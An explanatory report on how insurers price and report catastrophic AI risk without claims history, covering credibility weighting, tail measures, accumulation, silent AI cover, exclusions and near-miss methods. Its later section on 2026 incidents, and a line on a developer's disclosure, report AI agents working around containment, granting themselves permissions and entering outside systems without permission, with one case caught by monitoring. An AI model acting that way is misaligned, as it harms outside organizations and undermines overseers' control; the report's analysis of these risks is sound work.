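# Valuing and reporting catastrophic risk when there is no loss history

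## What loss history gives an insurer and what is missing without it

An insurer takes a premium now and promises to pay for certain losses later, so it has to set the premium before it knows what those losses will cost. For cars, houses and workplace injuries, it uses its loss history, the record of past claims, to estimate how often losses occur and how large they are.

No insurer has a record of claims from the large-scale failure of an AI model on which thousands of businesses depend, because no such failure has happened yet. Insurers still need estimates of losses like this to quote premiums, regulators need them to judge whether insurers could pay, companies need them to tell investors what they might owe, and governments need them to decide how much to spend on prevention.

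### Pricing from past claims

Car insurance shows the ordinary method. *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), the Casualty Actuarial Society's introductory textbook, gives round numbers that would suit a large car insurer. If the owners of 2,000,000 cars make 100,000 claims in a year, the frequency is 5%. If those claims cost $300 million in total, the average claim is $3,000. Each car costs the insurer 5% × $3,000 = $150 a year in claims. The premium covers this amount plus the cost of handling claims and running the business, and a profit. If the premium is $200, 75 cents of each premium dollar goes to claims.

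The $150 is a forecast based on past claims. Actuaries, the specialists who make these estimates, first adjust the record for inflation, changes in the law and changes in the mix of customers. They do not try to recover the insurer's past losses.

The forecast works because the insurer covers many drivers whose accidents are mostly unrelated. Suppose each car has at most one claim a year, always for $3,000. The yearly cost of a single car has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around an average) of about $654, more than four times the average itself. Across n independent cars, the standard deviation of the average cost is $654 divided by the square root of n. That is about $65 for 100 cars, $6.50 for 10,000 and less than 50 cents for 2 million. This is the law of large numbers, which, according to *Insurability of Cyber Risk* (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015), requires the risks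 in the pool to be independent and to have the same distribution of losses.

A small insurer has fewer claims, and its own average may owe a lot to luck. Actuaries use the word credibility for the weight that a record deserves. They blend the insurer's own experience with related experience from a wider group, such as all drivers in the region:

Estimate = Z × own experience + (1 − Z) × related experience

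Z runs from 0 to 1. In the most common method, the actuary first decides how many claims an insurer needs for its own data to get full weight. An actuary who wants a 90% chance that observed losses fall within 5% of their true expected value needs (1.645 / 0.05)² = 1,082 claims, because 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the average. With fewer claims, Z is √(number of claims / 1,082). In Werner and Modlin's example, an insurer with 100 claims has a Z of 0.30. The estimated cost per policy is $200 from its own data and $300 from the wider data, so the combined estimate is 0.30 × $200 + 0.70 × $300 = $270.

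The figure of 1,082 applies when every claim costs the same. When claim sizes vary, the insurer multiplies it by one plus the square of the ratio of the standard deviation of claim size to the average claim size. If the standard deviation is three times the average, the insurer needs ten times as many claims.

### Rare losses that arrive together

Take an invented insurer, Alder, which covers 2,000 businesses for up to $1 million each per year. All of them run on one AI model from Brant, an invented frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models). Alder pays when a failure of the model causes its policyholders a loss. Its exposure, everything it could have to pay for if the event happened, is 2,000 × $1 million = $2 billion. Suppose, unrealistically, that Alder knows the true probabilities for a year, with at most one failure in it:

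| Outcome in the year | Probability | Alder's loss |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 98% | $0 |
| Limited failure | 1% | $200 million |
| Wide failure | 0.8% | $500 million |
| Every policyholder claims the full limit | 0.2% | $2 billion |

The expected annual loss is the average loss per year, with each possible loss weighted by its probability. Here it is $2 million + $4 million + $4 million = $10 million.

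Without these probabilities, Alder would have to estimate its expected annual loss from past claims. There is a 67% chance that a twenty-year record would contain no claims, giving an average of zero. If the only loss were a single limited failure, the average would be exactly $10 million, which is correct only by luck. If the $2 billion outcome occurred once, the average would be at least $100 million, or ten times the expected loss. That outcome supplies 40% of the expected annual loss, but about 96% of twenty-year records would not contain it.

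Actuaries face this problem with natural disasters. Werner and Modlin warn that even thirty years of data may give the wrong expectation for hurricanes and earthquakes. Insurers therefore remove catastrophe losses from the ordinary record and replace them with an average from a simulation built by meteorologists, engineers and others. Actual losses fall below that average in most years and far exceed it in a few, so a run of quiet years is poor evidence that the average was too high.

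Credibility weighting does not solve Alder's problem either. With no claims, Z is zero, and the whole estimate rests on related experience. The professional standard that Werner and Modlin quote tells actuaries to use related experience only if its frequency, severity or other characteristics are reasonably similar, or can be made so by adjustment. It is hard to say what experience would pass that test for the first failure of its kind. One bad year could also mislead Alder by producing 2,000 claims, almost twice the number needed for full credibility, from a single event.

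An alternative method, Bühlmann credibility, counts observations instead of claims, so years without a claim also inform the estimate. It sets Z = N / (N + K), where N is the number of observations and K is the variance of results due to chance divided by the variance among the possible true averages. Suppose Alder's actuary thinks the yearly probability of failure is equally likely to be 1% or 3%. K is then 195. Twenty years without a failure get a weight of 20 / 215, about 9%, and lower the estimate from 2% to 1.8%. The estimate still depends mostly on the actuary's initial figures, which did not come from loss history.

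Pooling fails for a separate reason, accumulation, in which one event causes many losses across a portfolio. If every pair of policies has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average cost cannot fall below the single-policy standard deviation times the square root of ρ, however many policies the insurer sells. If the cars in the earlier example had a correlation of just 0.1, this minimum would be about $207, more than the $150 average cost. Selling more policies to users of the same model increases the possible loss and does little to make the average more predictable.

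An August 2026 article by Gen Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), illustrates the contrast with an invented cyber insurer. The insurer has 10,000 policies, each with a $2 million limit, and collects $150 million a year in premiums. About 2% of policyholders have a contained incident each year, at an average cost of $250,000, so ordinary losses come to about $50 million a year, which the insurer can estimate from its own record. But 4,000 of the policyholders use the same AI coding assistant. If an attacker corrupted the underlying model and used it to reach all of them, the insurer could owe up to $8 billion, or 53 years of premiums. The insurer can calculate this maximum from just the number of policies and their limits, but the calculation doesn't show how likely the event is.

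The same dependence can affect more than one insurer. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identify the concentration of customers on a few foundation models (general models on which other companies build products) as the only new insurability problem among those they examined, because an upstream failure can hit the clients of many insurers at once. A reinsurer that covers twenty insurers might therefore be exposed to the same risk through all of them. Leung and colleagues cite Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who thinks insurers may be able to absorb a very large AI loss at a single client but cannot readily price an AI provider's mistake that hits many clients together.

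In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. Gen Re illustrates the difference with two urns of 20 marbles each. A bet on drawing amber has a fair price for the first urn, where one marble is known to be amber, but not for the second, where nobody can see the colors. Gen Re compares the shared-model failure to the second urn, though whether events without precedent can have usable probabilities is disputed.

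### Measuring a loss that may never have happened

The expected annual loss alone gives an insurer little information about a catastrophe, because it combines the probability of a loss with its size. A 1% chance of losing $1 billion and a 10% chance of losing $100 million both average $10 million a year, but an insurer with $300 million available would survive only the smaller loss. Zeckhauser (1995), in *Insurance and Catastrophes*, criticized conventional models built on experience for blurring this distinction between probability and size. Several other measures keep the two separate.

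An exceedance curve shows, for each size of loss, the yearly probability of a loss at least that large. For Alder the probability is 2% at $200 million, 1% at $500 million and 0.2% at $2 billion. The return period is one divided by that probability, so the three losses have return periods of 50, 100 and 500 years.

The 1-in-200 loss is the smallest amount that the year's loss stays within with 99.5% probability. Actuaries also use the name 99.5% value at risk. In symbols, for a yearly loss L, it is the smallest x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ 0.995. Alder's loss stays within $200 million with 99% probability, which is not enough, and within $500 million with 99.8% probability, which is. Its 1-in-200 loss is therefore $500 million. (The return period of that same loss is 100 years, which looks like a contradiction. It arises because Alder's losses come in steps, and no step falls exactly at 200 years.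 On a smooth curve the two would agree.)

The tail average, or tail value at risk, is the average loss over the worst 0.5% of outcomes. For Alder, the $2 billion outcome makes up 0.2 percentage points of that tail and the $500 million outcome makes up the other 0.3. The average is (0.2 × $2,000 million + 0.3 × $500 million) / 0.5 = $1,100 million.

The choice between these last two measures matters a good deal for catastrophes. Suppose Alder had written policies with much higher limits, so that its worst outcome cost $20 billion and the rest of the table stayed the same. The 1-in-200 loss would still be $500 million, because it doesn't depend on the size of losses beyond the 99.5% point. The tail average would rise to $8.3 billion, but this sensitivity to extreme losses also means that it depends heavily on the part of the table that people know least about.

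A "1-in-200" loss has a 0.5% chance of happening each year. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one such loss is about 5% over ten years and 63% over two hundred. Two could come in consecutive years, and a century without one would not make the next year more dangerous. The calculation also assumes that the probability stays the same from year to year, which is a reasonable approximation for many earthquakes but a poor one for a technology that changes within months.

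### Which risks insurers can take on

Baruch Berliner published a checklist in 1982 that insurers use to decide whether a risk is suitable for insurance. Biener and colleagues apply a version with nine criteria, as does *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025). That report, written for the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, covers generative AI (systems that produce text, images, code and the like).

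| Criterion | What it requires | Difficulty with generative AI, according to Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Independent losses with probabilities that insurers can estimate | Without systematic validation, nobody can tell whether failures are random |
| Maximum possible loss | An amount the insurer can survive | Faulty code or misuse could disrupt many firms at once |
| Average loss | A moderate cost per event | Fines and reputational damage can be large |
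| Loss frequency | Enough events to learn from | Data are scarce, but should improve in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | Customers do not know far more than the insurer | Insurers struggle to check systems and safeguards |
| Premium | Covers the cost and remains affordable | Uncertainty pushes prices up |
| Coverage limits | High enough for customers | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
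| Public policy | Cover fits with social values | Harmful or biased output raises ethical objections |
| Legality | The law permits the cover | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

Jia and colleagues find that three criteria are hardest to meet for generative AI: maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry. Information asymmetry covers two problems: insured customers may take less care, and the customers with the worst systems may be the keenest to buy. Their early 2025 survey of 600 corporate insurance decision-makers gives some support to the second concern, since firms that had already suffered severe AI failures showed more demand for cover.

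They call their own ratings subjective, and they considered only risks to businesses, not harm to society. The table's frequency rating is probably too optimistic for catastrophic losses. As AI use grows, insurers will see more claims for wrong answers and copied images and will learn to price them, but they may not learn much from those claims about a failure that hits every customer at once. Some insurers already exclude AI losses from their policies, so they won't learn about those losses by paying claims.

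### Who needs the figure, and for what

Different readers use Alder's table for different purposes. Alder uses it to work out what premium would make the business worth taking. It starts from the expected annual loss of $10 million, or $5,000 per policy, and must then add its expenses and some return for bearing the risk of a $2 billion payout.

An insurance regulator asks whether Alder could still pay its policyholders after a very bad year. The 1-in-200 loss of $500 million and the tail average of $1.1 billion are both much more relevant to that question than the $10 million.

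Brant, like any company that might cause or suffer the loss, asks whether it has an obligation it should record in its accounts, or a possible one it should disclose to investors. A real danger of failure next year does not by itself mean that Brant already owes anyone money.

A public decision-maker, such as a government considering a safety rule for frontier developers, weighs the harm the rule would prevent against what the rule would cost. That comparison includes losses in full, even above Alder's $1 million limits, and harm to people who never bought a policy.

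## Deciding which losses to count

Alder's expected annual loss of $10 million depends on choices about what to count, such as leaving out whatever Brant would have to pay.

In a more specific example, someone uses Brant's model to carry out a cyberattack, or the model carries one out on its own while doing a task for a user, and the attack spreads through Brant's customers. Brant could pay at most $20 billion before running out of money. A third invented company, the insurer Crane, has sold Brant a liability policy that pays the first $500 million of what Brant owes to others.

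Lawyers already treat this kind of event as something insurance might cover. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* includes AI-enabled cyberattacks that spread through a shared vendor among the losses that may be eligible for coverage. The article also quotes a disclosure by Anthropic, a frontier developer, that its models have bypassed network restrictions and given themselves additional permissions.

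Anyone who wants to put a figure on the attack has to settle six things first:

| Choice | Question | Answer for Brant |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What has to happen? | A cyberattack with or by Brant's model spreads through its customers |
| Trigger | When does a loss start to count? | When the attack damages someone other than Brant |
| Period | Over what time? | One year, with at most one attack in it |
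| Whose loss | Who bears the cost? | Separate figures for Brant, Crane and society |
| Harms | Which kinds of damage? | For Brant and Crane, whatever Brant legally owes; for society, property damage, injury, deaths and lost output |
| End of responsibility | Where does the counting stop? | $20 billion for Brant, $500 million for Crane, no fixed limit for society |

### The event, the trigger and the period

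This event is narrower than the one Alder worried about. Alder pays for any failure of the model, including an ordinary outage, so its 2% yearly probability does not apply to the attack. The definition also excludes attacks in which a criminal uses Brant's model against a company with no connection to Brant's customers, even though the victim might sue Brant.

The trigger determines which year a loss belongs to, and sometimes whether it is insured. Suppose an attacker gets into customers' systems in November 2027, the systems fail in February 2028, and the customers sue in 2029. Under an "occurrence" policy, the insurer that covered Brant in February 2028 pays. Under a "claims-made" policy, the insurer that covers Brant in 2029 pays, but if that insurer added an AI exclusion at the last renewal, Brant may have no cover. Crane's policy is an occurrence policy, and all losses from an attack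 count in the year the damage begins.

The period for counting losses should match how long the decision applies. Crane looks at the twelve months of its policy, while a government considering a safety rule that will last ten years has to count ten years of possible attacks.

Insurers and their customers have also fought over what counts as one event. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that billions of dollars depended on whether the 2001 attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. The report was led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents. If the attack on Brant's customers came in two waves a month apart, and Crane's $500 million limit applied to each event, Crane could owe $1 billion. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies should name the factor that ties losses together, for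 example by specifying whether similar errors from one bad dataset count as a single loss. The Brant example avoids the problem by treating everything in a year as one attack.

### One attack, three different losses

These three invented attacks differ only in size and in how much of the harm Brant legally owes:

| Harm to society | Brant legally owes | Brant pays out, before insurance | Crane reimburses | Harm without compensation from Brant |
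|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.7 billion |
| $30 billion | $8 billion | $8 billion | $0.5 billion | $22 billion |
| $100 billion | $40 billion | $20 billion | $0.5 billion | $80 billion |

Crane loses the same amount in a $30 billion attack as in a $100 billion one, so it needs a good estimate of how often Brant will owe $500 million or more, but hardly needs to know how much more. Brant cares about the size of the loss up to $20 billion. Above that, bankruptcy limits what Brant pays but not the harm.

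Adding the columns together would count some losses twice, because Brant's $8 billion compensates people for part of the $30 billion harm. Some of the remaining $22 billion would fall on the victims' own insurers, including Alder. After paying a claim, an insurer can usually try to recover the money from whoever caused the loss, which would move some of Alder's loss to Brant.

Real developers could also owe far more than their insurance covers. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by the think tank CSIS, says that OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million in cover and that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds.

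### Which harms, and where responsibility ends

A cyberattack may destroy very little property. Most of the cost could come from lost income and restoring systems, so someone who counts only physical damage and injury could record almost no loss from an attack that shuts thousands of businesses. Trout and colleagues expect physical harm to become more common as AI agents move into buildings, vehicles and factories.

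Lost output needs careful counting because a company's lost income can exceed what society loses. If a shop closes for a week and its customers go elsewhere, its competitors gain much of what it lost. But counting only direct damage can understate society's loss. Trout and colleagues describe a disaster that causes about $100 billion in direct damage and cuts US economic output by several trillion dollars over five years, as insurers withdraw cover and businesses stop adopting AI. Counting that slowdown would multiply the loss many times over, though Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, stresses that the disaster is a scenario and not a forecast.

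Deaths enter the three figures differently. Crane and Brant count them only through the compensation that Brant has to pay, while society loses those lives whether or not anyone sues. (Some laws on catastrophic AI risk set their own thresholds in deaths and dollars.)

The hardest boundary to draw is legal liability. In the $30 billion attack, Brant might owe nothing if a court blamed only the criminal, or reach its $20 billion maximum if a court blamed Brant for everything. The $8 billion in the table therefore depends on assumptions about law as much as about technology. A customer might say that Brant's model was unsafe, and Brant might reply that the customer gave it too much access. Trout and colleagues think that without proper technical logs, it is often impossible to tell a fault in the model from a customer's setup mistake.

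Contracts also affect which losses to count. CSIS points out that AI vendors cap their liability, which shifts the remaining risk to the businesses that use their models and then to consumers. A cap in Brant's contract would limit what its customers could claim, but it generally wouldn't bind a hospital patient who never signed the contract.

### How an insurer maps accumulation

Crane has one policy to worry about. Alder has 2,000, and it needs to know how many of them one attack could reach.

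The first step is to list every policy that might pay, including those that never mention AI. Chubb, a large insurer, warns that one AI incident can trigger a customer's cyber, crime, general liability and other policies at once. Suppose 600 of Alder's 2,000 customers also hold a professional liability policy from Alder with a $1 million limit. A list of only cyber policies would leave out those 600 policies.

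Alder then looks for dependencies its policyholders share. It asks each policyholder which AI models, cloud providers and software tools it relies on, and who supplies those suppliers. The answers may be incomplete, because a business can use Brant's model inside another vendor's software without knowing it.

Finally, Alder groups the policies by shared dependency and adds up their limits. For Brant the total is 2,000 × $1 million + 600 × $1 million = $2.6 billion, whereas counting one policy per customer would give $2 billion. A policy can appear under both Brant and a cloud provider, so Alder should not add the totals for different dependencies.

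The total is a maximum. Trout and colleagues note that developers run several families of models with different weaknesses, and that most companies that build AI applications keep a backup model from another provider. A backup should help a lot in an outage, but it would help much less in the Brant attack, since switching models doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside a customer's systems.

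A map of suppliers also misses losses that no single supplier causes. One court ruling could make many unrelated businesses liable at once, and one method of attack might work on every developer's models. AI agents from different companies might trigger one another, much as trading algorithms have in flash crashes. Trout and colleagues want insurers to track which providers and tools agents rely on, and say that nobody currently does so systematically.

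### How concentrated the market is

Trout and colleagues write that over 80% of AI deployments depend on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. They take the figure from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. Its report, *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), puts Anthropic at 40%, OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21%, or 88% together.

These figures are estimated shares of what businesses spend on access to models through an API, the interface that lets one company's software send requests to another's model. They are not counts of deployments. Tully and colleagues asked about 500 US decision-makers what share of their AI work used each model. They then weighted the answers by the size of each business and compared the results with published company finances. TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025) points out that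 Menlo has also invested heavily in Anthropic. In Menlo's survey of 150 technical decision-makers that summer, the same three companies had 77%.

*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, from another venture capital firm, a16z, ranks the companies differently and gives OpenAI about 56% of business spending. In both surveys, a few companies dominate, but the difference between the surveys matters to an insurer. An attack through one developer reaches that developer's customers, so the largest single share is more useful than the combined share of three developers. That largest share is 40% in the first survey and about 56% in a16z's.

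Even that may be too low, because many businesses use more than one model. In data that a16z cites from the research firm Yipit, about 85% of roughly 1,000 companies used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic. A business that spends very little on Brant's model could still suffer an attack through it. The share of businesses that use a model at all is probably a better guide for adding up policy limits than its share of their spending.

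### Silent cyber

An insurer that maps its accumulation may find that it has promised to pay for a risk it never considered. This is called silent cover. The policy neither names nor excludes the risk, and the insurer charged no premium for it.

Insurers learned about the problem from NotPetya, malicious software that spread worldwide in 2017 after attackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The drug company Merck and the food company Mondelez claimed for their losses under property policies. Their insurers refused to pay, citing exclusions for acts of war, because Western governments had blamed the Russian military for the attack. The insurers had written those exclusions with armed conflict in mind, and the courts had to work out how they applied to malicious software. The disputes lasted years and ended in settlements, Merck's after a New Jersey appeals court had ruled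 in its favor.

Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, then issued bulletins requiring property insurers to state in their policy wording by 2020 whether cyber losses were included or excluded, as Leung and colleagues recount. Insurers can choose either under such a rule, but they can then see which policies belong on their accumulation map and charge for them.

### Silent AI cover and the new exclusions

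Most business insurance policies were written before anyone thought about AI agents, but their general wording may cover AI losses anyway. For example, according to the National Law Review, a cyber policy might pay for a data breach that involves an AI tool, and a technology company's professional liability policy might pay when an AI-based service fails. Leung and colleagues think this silent AI cover is harder to sort out than silent cyber cover, because AI might be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used to bring it about, the product that failed, or just part of the background.

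Trout and colleagues, citing a fact sheet by the broker Aon, say that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026. Both Aon and AIUC stand to gain if businesses buy separate AI cover, and Rosanes reports that some people in the industry think the warnings are exaggerated. Trout and colleagues also quote the view that many insurers don't know how exposed they are, which would make such a percentage hard to measure. The figure is best read as an informed judgment that silent cover is the norm.

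Insurers have started to remove cover for generative AI. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a part of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy wording for US insurers, published new exclusions for generative AI. Three of them, in use from January 2026, apply to commercial general liability policies, which businesses buy to cover claims by other people for injury and damage. The forms are optional, according to the blog Policyholder Pulse, so each insurer decides whether to add them.

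| Form | What the insurer stops covering when the claim arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Claims under cover for products and completed work |

Verisk's summary of CG 40 47, printed in Carrier Management (2026), uses the phrase "arising out of". According to the National Law Review, an insurer relying on those words may not have to show that AI was the only cause. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes) explains that a builder who used AI for one cost estimate could lose cover for a later claim on the whole project. Suppose the Brant attack disabled hospital equipment and injured patients. The hospital's general liability insurer might use CG 40 47 to refuse the patients' claims.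 The hospital's lost income would normally fall under its cyber policy, which these three forms do not change.

Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, searched US state filings and found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions through July 31, 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. Bloomberg Law describes the 2,369 as exclusions that insurers had "filed", but Rosanes gives 4,078 as the number filed. Each state's records are counted separately, so one insurer's form may appear many times, and neither number measures how many policies contain an exclusion. The search also missed most of the specialist insurers that don't have to file their wording with states. CSIS says more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and cites a report that state regulators had approved over 80% of requests. Even so, Bloomberg Law calls the rollout limited.

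If Alder excluded the Brant attack from all its policies, it would have no exposure to the attack. The harm to society would be the same at first, but Alder's customers would pay for the losses that Alder would have covered. Some of them would probably sue Brant, so the exclusion could increase what Brant and Crane pay.

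## Estimating how often the event will happen

Crane knows that an attack through Brant's model could cost it $500 million. To price the policy, it also needs to know how likely such an attack is in any one year, but it has no past attacks to count. It can still learn something from how long Brant has gone without an attack, incidents that came close, the safeguards an attack would have to defeat, and experts.

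### Years without an attack

No closed claim histories exist yet for AI agents, as Xu, Dai and colleagues point out in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), but an empty record is still evidence. Suppose Brant has sold its model for four years without such an attack. If attacks happen at random at an average rate of r a year, the probability of seeing none in n years is e^(−rn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%. Solving e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives r = ln(20) / n, and since ln(20) is almost exactly 3:

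Upper bound = 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For Brant it gives 3 / 4 = 0.75 attacks a year. If attacks really came that often, a clean record as long as Brant's would occur only about 5% of the time. Crane probably already doubted that the rate was that high.

The upper bound is not a best guess. To get one, Crane can use Bayesian statistics, which combines an initial view of the rate, called the prior, with the evidence. The Jeffreys prior is a standard choice for people who want their own opinions to have little influence. After x attacks in n years, it gives an average estimate of:

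Posterior mean = (x + 0.5) / n

With no attacks in four years, the estimated rate is 0.5 / 4 = 0.125 a year, or one attack every eight years. The 0.5 comes entirely from the prior. Another common prior treats every rate as equally plausible, which replaces the 0.5 with 1 and doubles the estimate to 0.25 a year. The second estimate will stay twice the first until an attack is recorded.

| Years without an attack | 95% upper bound, per year | Jeffreys estimate, per year |
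|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.005 |
| 600 | 0.005 | 0.0008 |

Crane would need about 600 years without the attack to claim from experience alone that it happens less than once in 200 years. The Jeffreys estimate falls to 1 in 200 after only 100 such years, but the record at that point would still be consistent with a rate six times higher.

Crane could try to gather data faster by including other developers' years. Five similar developers with four years each without the event make 20 developer-years, which lowers the upper bound for each to 0.15. This works only if the developers' risks are unrelated, which they may not be.

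The main weakness of counting clean years is that the formulas give every year equal weight. Brant's first model may have been too weak to carry out a serious attack, and it had fewer customers to spread through. If Crane thinks only the past year resembles the next one, n is 1, which raises the upper bound to 3 attacks a year and the Jeffreys estimate to 0.5.

### Learning from near misses

A precursor is an incident that could have become a catastrophe if more safeguards had failed. Precursors happen more often than catastrophes, so a few years can provide enough of them to be useful.

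The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used accident precursors since 1979 to study the risk that a reactor's core will overheat and be damaged. A review committee had recommended in 1978 that the agency make more use of operating data, and an inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident reached a similar conclusion the following year, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024).

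The work starts with the reports that plant operators must file when something goes wrong. A contractor compares each report with a list of warning signs, such as a loss of outside power, and drops about 85% of them. For the rest, NRC analysts see whether a simple calculation can rule the event out. If it can't, they adjust a computer model of that particular plant to match what happened and calculate one of two probabilities:

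- If something happened that could start an accident, such as an emergency shutdown, they calculate the probability that it would have ended in core damage.
- If equipment was broken but nothing had started an accident, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

If both apply, they use the higher result. An event generally counts as a precursor at 1 in a million and as a significant precursor at 1 in 1,000, although the precursor threshold is higher for some shutdowns. In 2002, inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found corrosion in the lid of the reactor vessel. Together with other faults at the plant, it had raised the probability of core damage by about 6 in 1,000. Three Mile Island is not on the list of significant precursors because its core was damaged.

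Analysts also look for faults that overlapped. If a backup generator fails its monthly test, it may have been broken since the previous test. If a second generator was down for maintenance during five days of that month, the plant was in much more danger on those days, so analysts calculate the risk for them separately. The plant model already allows for some maintenance, so they must avoid counting it twice.

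An insurer could turn precursors into a yearly frequency by adding up their probabilities:

Frequency = sum of each precursor's chance of becoming a catastrophe / number of years

Suppose Crane identifies six precursors a year for the Brant attack, each with a 1-in-500 chance of becoming the full event. The frequency is 6 × 1/500 = 1.2% a year. If one of the six had a 1-in-20 chance instead, the total would be 6%, and that precursor would account for five of the six percentage points.

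Real precursors are just as uneven in risk. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) covers 165 operator reports from 2024, of which 24 went to analysts and nine turned out to be precursors. The NRC found a tenth that no operator had reported in this way. Over the ten years to 2024 there were 74 precursors, and two of them made up about 65% of the total risk, which a count of precursors alone would not show.

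The 1-in-500 figure is therefore the weak point of the method. The NRC maintains 67 plant models that cover every operating US reactor (Coyne, 2024, *An Overview of Current Risk-Informed Decision-Making Research Activities*), so it can calculate such figures. No one has a comparable model of the safeguards that would keep an AI incident from becoming a catastrophe, so Crane would have to estimate the figure by judgment.

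### The AI agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from four developers entered outside computer systems without permission. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* says that OpenAI's agents worked around the restrictions meant to contain them, while Google, Meta and Anthropic blamed wrongly configured tests that had left their models connected to the internet. Related activity falls into about six groups:

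| Developer | What the agents reached | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models | A security test in July |
| OpenAI | An Australian government site for Medicare statistics | A research task |
| OpenAI | Websites of other governments, universities and institutions | Research tasks |
| Google | Three companies' systems | A security test in May |
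| Meta | One company's systems | A security test |
| Anthropic | Outside systems | Security tests |

The count depends heavily on which unit the insurer uses. There were four developers and six groups of incidents, but OpenAI alone had notified more than 100 organizations by late September that its agents might have affected them. If Crane gave each unit a 1-in-500 chance of becoming a catastrophe, it would get 0.8% a year from the developers, 1.2% from the groups and about 18% from 100 organizations. An insurer therefore has to choose the unit before estimating its chance of becoming a catastrophe. That chance should be much smaller for one website among a hundred than for a breach that involved hundreds of agents.

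Whether these incidents count as precursors depends on what else would have had to go wrong for a catastrophe to follow. The Hugging Face incident is the strongest case. About 700 agents took part, the activity lasted from July 8 to 13, and OpenAI has conceded that earlier warning signs could have prompted a faster response. Many companies rely on the platform, so an intruder could have harmed them too by corrupting what they download. For that to happen, the intruder would have had to keep going after the first breach, and the companies would have had to miss the corruption.

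The Australian incident is a weaker candidate. The Indian Express' *From Australia’s Medicare to US government websites* reports that officials found no evidence of access to personal Medicare information. There is also no obvious way to reach thousands of businesses through a health statistics site. The NRC would probably drop a comparable report in its first screening.

The same article describes a case in which a safeguard worked. An OpenAI agent in a restricted environment contacted an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and the company eventually stopped the run. To treat this as a precursor, an analyst would ask how often the software misses such behavior and what the agent could have done in the meantime. Developers may be able to estimate the miss rate from their own tests, and Crane could ask Brant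 for those results before selling the policy.

Most of the incidents happened during tests and research, whereas the Brant attack spreads through paying customers. They are also weak evidence about criminals who use AI on purpose. A September campaign described in Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* is closer to the Brant attack in that respect. Attackers used AI to exploit a weakness in widely used printing software and compromised at least 395 organizations in 48 countries, but they did not gain full control of most victims' networks. The campaign is only a partial match, because the product the attackers spread through was not an AI model.

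Crane might reasonably accept just two precursors for the year, Hugging Face and the printing software. If each had a 1-in-500 chance of leading to the event, the estimate would be 0.4% a year, but at 1 in 50 it would be 4%. The public accounts don't contain enough information to determine which is right.

The nuclear method also doesn't cover deliberate attacks, because the NRC leaves security-related reports out of the program. Unlike a pump failure, an attack might be timed for when the backup is down for maintenance. A publicized near miss can also raise the odds if criminals copy the method, or lower them if defenders fix the weakness.

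### What incident databases count

Crane's list of precursors is probably incomplete. India's national cybersecurity agency warned in October 2026 that AI agents had entered the systems of several Indian organizations, and Eurasia Review notes that none of the victims knew until the AI developers told them. According to the blog post *The Tireless Threat*, OpenAI took about three months after detecting the Australian activity to notify the authorities, so a count of precursors made in the summer would have left it out.

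Public databases cover AI incidents more widely, but companies mostly have no legal duty to report to them. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* summarizes a study by Martin Eling, who co-wrote the Geneva Association report. In the four databases of incidents and lawsuits he studied, recorded cases grew by between 29.7% and 62.2% a year. Over five years, the lower rate would multiply the number of cases by about 3.7 and the higher rate by about 11. Eling warns that the growth partly reflects more reporting, wider use of AI and changes in what the databases cover, and that nobody should read it as an actuarial estimate of losses.

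Some of these biases raise the count and others lower it. A chatbot's embarrassing answer is easy to report, and several outlets may cover it, while a company that restores a damaged system may never tell anyone about the damage. As AI gets more attention, reports could rise even if the number of failures does not.

A raw count of incidents also has to be divided by the amount of use. If incidents double while use of AI quadruples, the rate per use has halved, although an insurer with four times as many customers would still see twice as many losses. Trout and colleagues therefore compare an index of incidents with an index of usage. In the OECD's database, Eling found that the rate of physical harm was more than twice as high for systems without human oversight as for fully supervised ones. Oversight might explain only part of that gap, because companies may supervise different kinds of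 systems from those they leave unsupervised, so Crane could be wrong to charge unsupervised customers double on this evidence.

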